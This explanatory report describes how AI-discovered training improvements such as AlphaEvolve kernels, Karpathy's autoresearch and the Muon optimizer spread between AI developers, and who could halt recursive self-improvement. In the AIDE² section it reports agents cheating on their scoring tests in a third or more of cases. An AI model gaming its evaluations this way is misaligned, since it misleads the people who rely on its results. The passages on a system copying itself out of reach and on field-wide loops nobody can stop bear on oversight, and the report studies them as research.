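# How AI-discovered algorithmic improvements spread between developers, and who could stop them

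## What spreads when an AI improvement spreads

An algorithmic improvement in AI is a change in method that gives the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. It can be a new arrangement of a model's parts, a better rule for correcting the model during training, a different way of choosing data, or faster low-level code. For most of the field's history, people found these changes, but AI systems now find some of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes signs over the past year of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

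Improvements seldom stay with the developer that found them, because developers publish papers, share code, release models for download and hire each other's staff. Sometimes two teams also find the same improvement independently. A change that one company's AI system finds can therefore end up in other companies' models. Anyone who wants to slow or stop this spread has to know exactly what moves between developers and whether anyone can withdraw it.

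### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights, or parameters) that together turn a text into a prediction of how it continues. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of a passage, and an optimizer, the rule for making corrections, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers or reward it for correct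 ones.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The training recipe is the set of choices that define the training run: architecture, data mix, optimizer, schedules, settings and their order. Two developers with identical chips but different recipes will get different models.

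An algorithmic improvement changes the method used to build or train a model. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train later designs to the accuracy that AlexNet, an image classifier, reached in 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen by a factor of 44. EfficientNet, the most efficient design they measured, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed eleven times fewer passes, so it used 4.3 times fewer operations overall.

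### Effective compute

Since methods and hardware both count, researchers combine them in a single figure, effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the physical training compute. A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a reference method, for which A = 1. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability, so halving that compute doubles A.

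A frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable at the time, and a follower reaches the same capability later, after a delay called the lag. Suppose the frontier developer trains with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the follower with 2 × 10²⁵, both using the reference method. If the follower learns of a change that triples efficiency and adopts it, its effective compute rises to 3 × 2 × 10²⁵ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it matches the frontier developer's existing model without buying more chips. If the frontier developer adopts the same change, its effective compute rises to 18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which restores the threefold gap.

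Hernandez and Brown did the same multiplication for the field as a whole. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2012, and methods had become 25 times more efficient, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They noted that this estimate was more speculative than the rest of their paper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later applied the idea to language models, with separate growth rates for effective data and effective parameters.

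The formula treats A as one number that holds at every scale, but A often varies with scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a tiny model and a factor of ten on an enormous one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case, comparing the transformer, the architecture behind most current models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating from test models of at most 29 million parameters to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. Such a change is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the compute used. In the example above, the follower might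 gain a factor of two from the same change that gives the frontier developer a factor of three.

Combining improvements can also yield less than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, they predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together produced a 7.9-fold saving. A follower that adopts ten published improvements, each worth a factor of 1.2, therefore can't count on a sixfold gain. Measured progress also depends on the baseline, and the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. Effective compute counts both reproducing an old capability with less compute and reaching a new one as the same kind of progress, while *GATE* treats them separately.

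### Ideas, artifacts and know-how

What leaves a developer can be an idea, an artifact or know-how.

An idea fits into a few lines of text or code. Influential guidance from 2020 told developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models and less on more data. Two years later, other researchers found that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion. That finding fits in one sentence, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it gives a 3.7-fold saving in compute at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had really been following the old rule. Copying an idea is free, though the recipient still needs compute to test and use it.

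Nobody can recall an idea once it gets out, so it has to be protected before then. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that companies increasingly keep algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons, and that security against their theft is probably more neglected than security for weights. It treats how to limit the spread of a secret after its release as an open research question. Trade secret law doesn't solve this problem, because information that is generally known, or that others can readily work out, cannot be a trade secret, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

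An artifact is a file, such as a model's weights, a dataset or a log of a model's outputs. Copying one takes bandwidth and storage. Weights are the most valuable kind because they embody the compute, data and algorithmic work that went into the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), quoting Nevo and colleagues, notes that whoever obtains them can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Logs of outputs matter because developers can use them for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can gain some of the teacher's capability even if nobody copies the teacher's weights.

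A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off a customer's access. It loses that control once it publishes them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but no one can delete the copies already made. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes fingerprints that let a developer trace derivative models back to the original, and adds that these are harder to sustain in open weights than behind an interface the developer controls.

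People can gain a capability from an artifact, such as a model's weights, without learning the method that produced it. Most publicly released models come without their training code or data. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that an organisation that depends on such a model can keep using and fine-tuning it, but cannot rebuild it with a different data mix, training objective or architecture without the recipe and the upstream materials. Nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture, so releasing the weights also reveals any improvement to the architecture, but improvements to the optimizer or the data selection may stay hidden.

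Know-how is what staff have learned by doing and often never written down. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes training on large amounts of compute as a sophisticated engineering challenge that requires talented researchers. Hernandez and Brown met a small version of this problem, even though they worked largely from public code. Smoothing the schedule that sets the size of corrections during training often changed their efficiency measurements by a factor of two to four. When they removed a standard component, batch normalization, from a design called ShuffleNet, they could not get the network to learn, and they suspected that its starting weights needed to be set with special care. These anecdotes come from small image models and don't show how much of a frontier recipe's value consists of know-how, but they suggest why it is the slowest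 of the three to copy. Know-how spreads when people change jobs or spend time teaching others. An employer can try to retain its staff, but it cannot take back what they remember after they leave.

### Degrees of AI discovery

An AI-discovered improvement is one that an AI system proposed and tested, with people setting the goal and the measure of success. In many other cases, AI does less or more than this. The kinds below run from least to most AI involvement. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions systems of most of these kinds.

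| What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Tunes settings, such as the size of corrections | Choose the design, the range of settings and the score |
| Searches among architectures | Define the building blocks and the score |
| Writes programs and keeps those that score better, as AlphaEvolve does | Pose the problem and write the scoring test |
| Forms hypotheses, plans experiments and interprets results ("AI Scientist" systems) | Set the topic and judge the findings |
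| Chooses the research question | Supply the compute and decide whether to use the results |

Automated tuning barely meets the definition, since the system tests a great deal and proposes very little. A system that picks its own question falls outside the definition, because people no longer set the goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish R&D that AI could do on its own at equal cost, which they call automatable, from R&D that AI actually does. The two can differ because a company might keep researchers involved long after it could do without them.

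The degree of AI involvement in an improvement makes little difference to copying, since code is equally easy to reuse whether a person or a program wrote it. It matters more for control, because someone can refuse to continue at each decision left to people.

### Three loops

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for several different processes, and who could stop the process depends on which one they mean.

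In the most literal form of AI self-improvement, a single system edits itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that it would need complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system like this can prove. Whoever operates the computers running such a system can stop it by switching them off, provided it has not copied itself elsewhere.

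In the next version, a developer uses its current model to help build the successor. Better algorithms make the model more capable, which helps the developer find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in an input, and multiply the elasticities around the loop. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency yields 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability yields 0.8% faster discovery, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. They then add the direct effect of past progress on further discovery. If that effect is 0.3, the total is 0.7, which is below one, so growth fades unless the developer adds people or chips. If the total were above one, growth would accelerate without them.

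On a rough calibration, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimated gain since coding agents arrived is about 9% per point, and rising. This feedback loop runs inside a company, where particular people approve the budget and the training runs, so a chief executive or a board can end it however strong it becomes.

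In the remaining loop, which runs through the whole field, a gain at one organisation raises research productivity at another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lists how this happens. Developers observe competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software, recruit from a common labour market, share infrastructure and sometimes use the same models. His model assigns each developer a reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder that research has become. Small gains compound over development cycles if the number is above one and die away if it is below one. For a group of developers, he puts these numbers and the transfers between every pair into a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue (its spectral radius) replaces the single number.

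If developers are identical, the eigenvalue is the total further improvement that one unit of improvement leads to, in-house and at the other developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unit at any of ten developers leads to another 0.5 units in-house and 0.1 units at each of the nine others. The eigenvalue is then 0.5 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.4, so gains compound, whereas a developer on its own would have an eigenvalue of 0.5 and its gains would die out. If one developer stops, the eigenvalue for the remaining nine is still 1.3. At least five of the ten would have to stop for it to fall below one, and even then ordinary research would continue to produce progress.

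Burtsev proves that a field can amplify itself in this way even when no single member does. It is not known whether today's field does so, because nobody has measured the transfers between developers, and Burtsev calls all his multi-developer settings illustrative. There is good evidence that such transfers happen. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that proprietary developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that advances in closed systems often inform open research.

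This kind of progress, field-wide improvement, comes from many developers building on each other's results, and none of them owns or directs the whole. If a chief executive halts her company's training, the ideas it has published and the weights it has released stay in use, and she has no authority to stop the other nine developers. Unlike the other two loops, the field-wide loop raises the question of whether anyone has the authority to stop them.

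## What AI systems have discovered so far

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which writes programs and keeps those that score better. Google was already using one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Other developers have since applied the same loop of proposing, testing and selecting to small public training recipes, post-training, and the code of research agents (language models that run experiments on their own).

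### AlphaEvolve

A person gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens in each round:

1. The system picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with other earlier programs and their scores.
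2. A language model proposes an edit to the code.
3. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the result.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score, and later rounds can build on it.

The system needs to test thousands of candidates, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Google can therefore use around 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. The method works only when a program can score the candidates, which excludes any problem that needs experiments by hand.

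The discovery most relevant to AI training concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, in this case matrix multiplication. The kernel divides each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the compiler. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing tile sizes, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one, timing each candidate on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google collected matrix shapes from real use, used half of them in the search and held back the other half for testing.

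The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The second figure is much smaller because training involves many other operations, and the two are consistent if this kernel took up about a twentieth of training time. This raised the efficiency factor A in effective compute by about 1%. Google also saved labour, though its accounts differ on how much. Novikov and colleagues say that days of automated search replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks.

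In the announcement, Google DeepMind also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a kernel that computes attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate each piece of a text to the others. It gives no figure for the effect on the cost of a whole training run. Another discovery, a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. A further discovery removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, but Google's standard chip-design tools caught the same bits independently, so the change added little by itself.

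Google published some of these discoveries. Its mathematical results are in a public notebook, including a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which improved on an algorithm from 1969. The white paper includes the full job-scheduling rule, which is seven lines long. It also describes the search for the tile-size rule and the result, but leaves out the code. Outsiders learned that such a search could beat Google's engineers by 23%, but only Google could use the rule.

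A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Meta has a similar system for the mix of AI chips it uses. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels that run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Meta's production workloads and a drop in development time from weeks to hours. All these figures come from the companies that own the systems.

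### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a much simpler version of the loop in March 2026. In his system, autoresearch, a person writes instructions in a plain text file. An AI coding agent may edit one other file, about 630 lines of Python that define a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop. The agent may not change the data preparation or scoring code.

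In each experiment, the agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how well the model predicts text it did not train on. If the prediction error falls, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries something else. Because every run lasts five minutes, an edit that slows the code down must help the model learn enough more from each example to make up for seeing fewer examples.

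Karpathy let the agent work for about two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer one. This cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to the Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

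The leaderboard for this task is part of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a public code base for training small chat models on eight Nvidia H100 chips. On 4 March 2026, just before the autoresearch result, Karpathy and another contributor cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, by switching to a different public dataset. That one change saved more than twice the 11% that the agent's 20 edits saved together. A later round of automated search brought the time down to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog, a software company.

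Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that large AI companies have used for years to search automatically for better designs and settings. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, look things up on the internet and learn from its earlier experiments. Whether the method is new does not affect the measured gain.

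The transfer from 12 to 24 layers is good evidence that the edits help at more than one model size. *nanochat* also requires every accepted change to work at all depths. But training even the larger model takes only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the previous section's example of a frontier run. Karpathy accepts that the work is much more complex at scale, though he expects every frontier developer to do it.

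Anyone can use these discoveries, because Karpathy publishes his code under a licence that allows free reuse. Autoresearch itself spread within the same month. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, posted about running it overnight on a model trained on company data. By Lütke's own figure, 37 experiments improved the model's performance by 19%.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

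The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants publish the code for every record, so readers can compare AI contributions with a long history of human ones. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

In April 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 speedrun records by how non-obvious the idea was. Upgrading a software library counts as shallow, and a change that takes expertise to adapt counts as moderate. Deep ideas are novel, and breakthroughs are new research that others adopt widely. One breakthrough is the Muon optimizer, which people invented for the speedrun and developers later used in large models.

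The contest's official history credits four records to AI agents, each together with a human:

| Agent | Developer | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Hiverge AI | How the chips share the work, and connections that skip layers |
| Locus | Intology | Merged steps of the error calculation into one kernel |
| Aster | Aster Lab | How a kernel reads and writes memory |
| Station | Dualverse AI | The minimum size of corrections, and a stage of training on short sequences |

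METR rates all four as shallow to moderate and as borrowed or adapted from existing work. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months.

Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speed-up, and deep ideas and breakthroughs for the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR also sorted the records by origin, and most of the progress came from the spread of earlier improvements. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ideas a 3-fold gain, and ideas invented in the contest a 1.6-fold gain.

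METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from the four AI records. They look much like other recent records, and four are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The history omits failed attempts, and nobody has disclosed how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. The relevant ideas may also have been in the training data of the agents' language models. In that case, an agent is applying a published improvement to new code, which still spreads the improvement but is not much of a discovery.

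Further gains have since become hard to achieve. In a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, Prime Intellect ran agents about 10,000 times to lower the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

### Teams of specialist agents

Ning, Li and colleagues (May 2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, divided the search among agents with different jobs, such as architecture, data or the optimizer. The agents shared a log of every trial, including its hypothesis, code edit, score and any crash. People set up the tasks, and the agents then chose which trials to run on three public recipes.

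| Task | Measure | Before | After | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: a language model of at most 16 MB | Prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12: a 12-layer language model | Composite test score (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: an image classifier | Seconds of training, with accuracy of at least 96% | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

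The relative gains were 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%. They can't be used to rank the agents' work on the three tasks, because they measure different things and the agents' starting points differed. For Parameter Golf, the agents began with a leading entry from a public leaderboard, which many people had already tuned. For NanoChat, they began with the unmodified standard recipe, and one agent found that the attention code was running slowly on the team's chips. It switched to a faster version, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. A developer whose code already used the faster version would gain nothing from that edit. METR (2026) recommends testing agents on problems that people have already optimised extensively, because success there is better evidence of real-world usefulness.

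In 200 Parameter Golf trials with the shared log, the agents found 16 improvements and lowered the error by 0.73%, compared with 3 improvements and 0.33% in 200 trials without it. This compares single runs on one task, but it suggests that a record of past trials, including failures, helps whoever searches next. Ning and colleagues have put their code and an archive of results online, so other teams can start from both. They say that their agents combined known techniques and that none of the proposals was as new as the transformer had been.

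### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites agents

In the work so far, agents improved kernels or training recipes, but AIDE², a system that the company Weco AI described in September 2026, improves the research agent itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left the underlying language models unchanged and worked on the harness, the code around a model that controls what it tries next, what information it keeps and how it checks its results.

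The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve programs on a set of AI research tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and scores, and proposes a rewrite. The system keeps the rewrite only if the new version does better on test data that the research agent never sees. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

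The final version also matched or beat the company's own agent on four other benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. On another set of tasks, it cheated on its scoring tests in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting version.

For the loop to accelerate, an improved agent would also have to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by using one of the discovered agents to run the outer loop. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it was better at this than the human-built agent, and repeating the runs was too expensive.

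AIDE² is a borderline case of an algorithmic improvement as this report uses the term, because it makes research more efficient without changing how anyone trains a model. Its discoveries, which include a new search policy and ways of compressing an agent's memory, are still fairly portable because other developers can try them with their own agents. Weco AI used language models from Anthropic and Google, so a company can do this kind of research without its own frontier model.

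### Athanor: agents that post-train a model

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is among the newest public results and uses a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave four agents eight chips each and asked them to post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has only been pre-trained. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which experiments to run. They could not use a stronger model as a teacher, and they did not know that the researchers had held back a second set of tests.

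After 104 hours, the model's score had risen from 15.9 to 67.3 on the six known tests and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden tests. Alibaba's own post-trained version, released in July 2025, scored 66.5 and 47.9. Under the slightly different test settings the agents used, their model scored 66.1 and Alibaba's scored 66.4, so the two are best considered tied. The campaign cost about $12,000, including chip rental and the agents' use of Claude.

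The agents reached this result by combining known methods. They trained the model on worked examples of reasoning, rewarded it for correct answers, merged the weights of several versions and trained the merged model on its own outputs. One agent changed how the model generates its attempts during the reward stage. Much of the public data they used came from stronger models, so the training was not entirely without a teacher. The agents seldom checked whether the answers in their data were correct. Within the first hour, all four had settled on the same public collection of reasoning examples, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the agents being copies of one model.

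A frontier developer learns little from this result about building better models, since it could already do as well, but the result matters more to developers behind the frontier. Anyone can download the starting weights and the data, and Zhou and colleagues describe Athanor as an open system. With these, $12,000 and access to Claude, a small team could turn a raw model into a usable one without hiring post-training specialists. The team would still depend on someone else releasing the raw model and on Anthropic continuing to sell access to the agents.

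### What companies report about their own closed work

Frontier developers have far more compute for this kind of search than Karpathy or a university group, but outsiders can rarely check their results. Anthropic reports that the speed-up its models achieve when they optimise training code has grown from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. This figure is for a piece of code on a test, and the speed-up of a full training run can be much smaller. Google's 23% speed-up of a kernel, for example, made the full training run only 1% faster.

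Anthropic's other measure, the R&D Automation Index, estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings made by its own models. The index describes who does the work, so a high share could accompany many discoveries or few.

Other companies disclose even less. *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, June 2026) claims that the company Recursive had the best results on nanochat, the NanoGPT speedrun and kernel tests, but gives no numbers.

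### Portable or tied to one developer?

A copied improvement helps only a developer that has the same problem. Two of the faults that Karpathy's agent found in nanochat were a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and missing regularization, a technique that keeps weights from growing too large. A developer whose code already has both would gain nothing from copying the fixes. Google's published scheduling rule is only seven lines long, but the search fitted it to Google's own mix of jobs and machines.

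Of these discoveries, kernels are the most closely tied to the developer that owns them. In one case, *KernelEvolve* merged a matrix multiplication with the step that follows it, so the chip could do both without moving data in between. *KernelEvolve* notes that a human expert might think of merging the steps, but finding the exact tile sizes for Meta's workloads takes long trial and error. The idea of merging the steps could help almost anyone, but the tile sizes suit particular chips and matrix shapes. Changes to a training recipe transfer more easily between chips, although the public examples come from small models and their value may change with scale.

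The search method is easier to transfer between developers than most of the improvements it finds. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to customers, and programmers outside Google have written an open-source version called OpenEvolve. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, according to Google DeepMind. Google doesn't say how well Klarna had tuned its code beforehand, so the gain may not be typical. Even so, Klarna could search for improvements to its own model without needing Google's tile sizes.

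Keeping a discovery secret protects that discovery, but other developers can still search for an equivalent. To do so, they need a reliable way to score candidates, enough compute to test them, and a capable language model, either rented or open-weight.

None of the public discoveries is nearly as important as the transformer. Most are small gains, fixes to particular code or new combinations of known methods. That may partly reflect commercial secrecy, since companies have the most reason to hide large, portable improvements.

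## Publication and shared code

Companies may be hiding their largest improvements, but much AI research still happens in public. Researchers post their results with code, and some readers build on them. AI agents now both read this work and contribute to it.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, the cycle has four steps:

1. A contestant changes the training code and submits it with logs of the runs.
2. The organisers check that the model reaches the target. In the part of the contest that covers only optimizers, the result has to clear a margin that rules out most lucky runs.
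3. The accepted code becomes the record, and anyone can download it.
4. The next contestant starts from that code and tries to beat it.

Contestants don't need the previous record holder's permission at any step. In most of the first 20 records, they were catching up with published research, and only one of those records relied on a new invention. About a third of the records set from January 2025 to March 2026 relied on new inventions.

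### How Muon spread

The only invention among the first 20 records was Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and six colleagues, all human, published in 2024. It has since spread from the contest to the training of some of the largest open-weight models.

The standard optimizer, AdamW, adjusts the correction for each weight separately, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. The gradient G shows how the error changes with each weight in the matrix W. At each training step, Muon does the following:

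1. It adds G to a fading total of earlier gradients: M ← μM + G, with μ below one.
2. It splits M into independent directions of change, each with its own strength: M = UΣVᵀ. The strengths, called singular values, are the diagonal entries of Σ.
3. It sets every strength to one, which leaves O = UVᵀ.
4. It changes the weights: W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose M has three directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1. Without the third step, the model would change a hundred times as much in the first direction as in the last. Muon changes the model equally in all three, so the strongest direction does not dominate training.

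Splitting a matrix exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication (the Newton–Schulz procedure). Muon first scales M so that every strength lies between 0 and 1. Each round then replaces a strength x with ax + bx³ + cx⁵. With one common choice of coefficients (a = 3.4445, b = −4.775, c = 2.0315), a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Over the remaining three rounds it stays between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to 1 in practice.

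The software package's web page, *Muon optimizer*, lists a 1.35-fold improvement in the speedrun record. Jordan has said he sees no relationship between how good an optimizer's results look in a paper and whether it works, and that he trusts only speedruns. The speedrun record was therefore an unusually credible advertisement, although it came from a model with only 124 million parameters.

| Date | Step |
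|---|---|
| 2024 | Jordan and colleagues set a speedrun record with Muon |
| February 2025 | Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* and trains a model called Moonlight |
| Later in 2025 | Moonshot uses Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Zhipu AI uses it for GLM-4.5 |
| 2026 | Zhipu AI uses it for GLM-5, and DeepSeek uses it for DeepSeek-V4 |

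The speedrun's first record dates from May 2024, so Moonshot took at most nine months to read about Muon, adapt it and publish the results. By the end of 2025, two companies had used Muon in large models. All three companies in the table publish technical reports and model weights. *DGA-MUON* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) names the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek families as examples of Muon's wide adoption.

Moonshot had to change Muon before it worked well in large models. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes two problems. The weights could grow so large that bf16, the 16-bit number format common in training, no longer stored them precisely. Muon also handles only matrices, so developers had to keep Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, for the other parameters and tune a second learning rate. Moonshot's version changes the last step to:

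W ← W − η(γO + λW), with γ = 0.2 × √max(m, n)

The term λW shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which stops them from growing too large. The factor γ corrects for the shape of the matrix. In an m × n matrix O whose strengths are all one, the typical entry has size 1/√max(m, n), so without γ, larger matrices would get smaller changes. For a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, the typical entry is 1/64, or about 0.016. Multiplying by γ, which is 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, brings it to 0.2. With γ, the typical entry is 0.2 for any matrix shape. This is about the size of a typical AdamW change, so a developer can use the same learning rate for both optimizers.

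Later developers copied this correction along with the optimizer. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Moonlight and Kimi K2 use the constant 0.2, and DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18. *AdaMuon* introduced a variant of Moonshot's version in July 2025, five months after Moonshot's paper. Other developers did not need to solve the scaling problems again, because Moonshot had published the solution as one line of mathematics.

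### What made Muon hard to adopt

Anyone could read about Muon, but running it efficiently on a large model was harder. Its developers estimated, based on small models, that it added less than 3% to running time. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of 7 billion parameters on four Nvidia GH200 chips and found that Muon's optimizer step took 26 times as long as AdamW's. The optimizer step is only part of training, so the whole run would slow down by much less, but the delay could still offset much of what Muon saves.

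Muon is harder than AdamW to use on large models, partly because its computation grows faster with matrix size. For a square matrix with n rows, Muon's five rounds of Newton–Schulz take about 30n³ operations, while AdamW's work is proportional to the number of weights, n². Doubling n therefore multiplies Muon's work by eight and AdamW's by four. Splitting a large model's weights across many chips adds another difficulty. AdamW can update each piece where it is, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so the chips must first exchange their pieces.

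Amsel and colleagues explain Moonshot's success by three features of its set-up:

- Early releases of two common training libraries, PyTorch and Megatron-LM, happened to store the optimizer's data in a layout that suited Muon. Newer releases have dropped that layout.
- Moonshot's model is a mixture of experts, which means that it consists of many small networks and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Most of its matrices therefore stay small, even with a trillion parameters.
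- Moonshot divided the work among its chips by layer and by expert, so most matrices were already whole on one chip.

Another developer with a different architecture or newer libraries could copy Moonshot's formula exactly and gain less from it. This kind of dependence is easy to miss because Moonshot did not choose the library layout to suit Muon and might not have known to mention it.

Other researchers have also published ways to reduce the problem. An optimizer called Dion replaced the large matrix with a compressed approximation before the expensive step. Its successor, Trion, found the approximation in a simpler way and performed better. Dion3 is simpler still and picks some of the matrix's rows or columns at each step. Together with faster kernels and less communication between chips, this selection cut the optimizer step from 26 times AdamW's to 4 times. The Dion3 team, which includes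 people from Princeton, Nvidia and Microsoft Research, released the code as two packages that anyone can install. Moonshot published its work in February 2025, and 18 months later it could download an improvement that American researchers had made partly by studying that work.

### Agents in the optimizer contest

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows in detail how agents use other people's work. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, spent two weeks and about 14,000 chip-hours trying to beat the speedrun's human optimizer record of 2,990 training steps.

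| Stage | What the agents had to work with | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | The contest's past records and current submissions | 3,296 | 3,100 |
| After a handoff | Also the other agent's best directions | 3,205 | not given |
| Novelty run | Only ideas that passed a novelty check | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second continuation | Notes from both agents' earlier runs | 3,037 | 3,040 |
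| Third continuation | The same approach, after the human record had moved ahead | 2,950 | 2,930 |

The novelty check ruled out recombining ideas from the public leaderboard, papers and the agents' own earlier notes. Neither agent could make any of its new ideas work. In the other runs, both did well at tuning settings and combining known methods.

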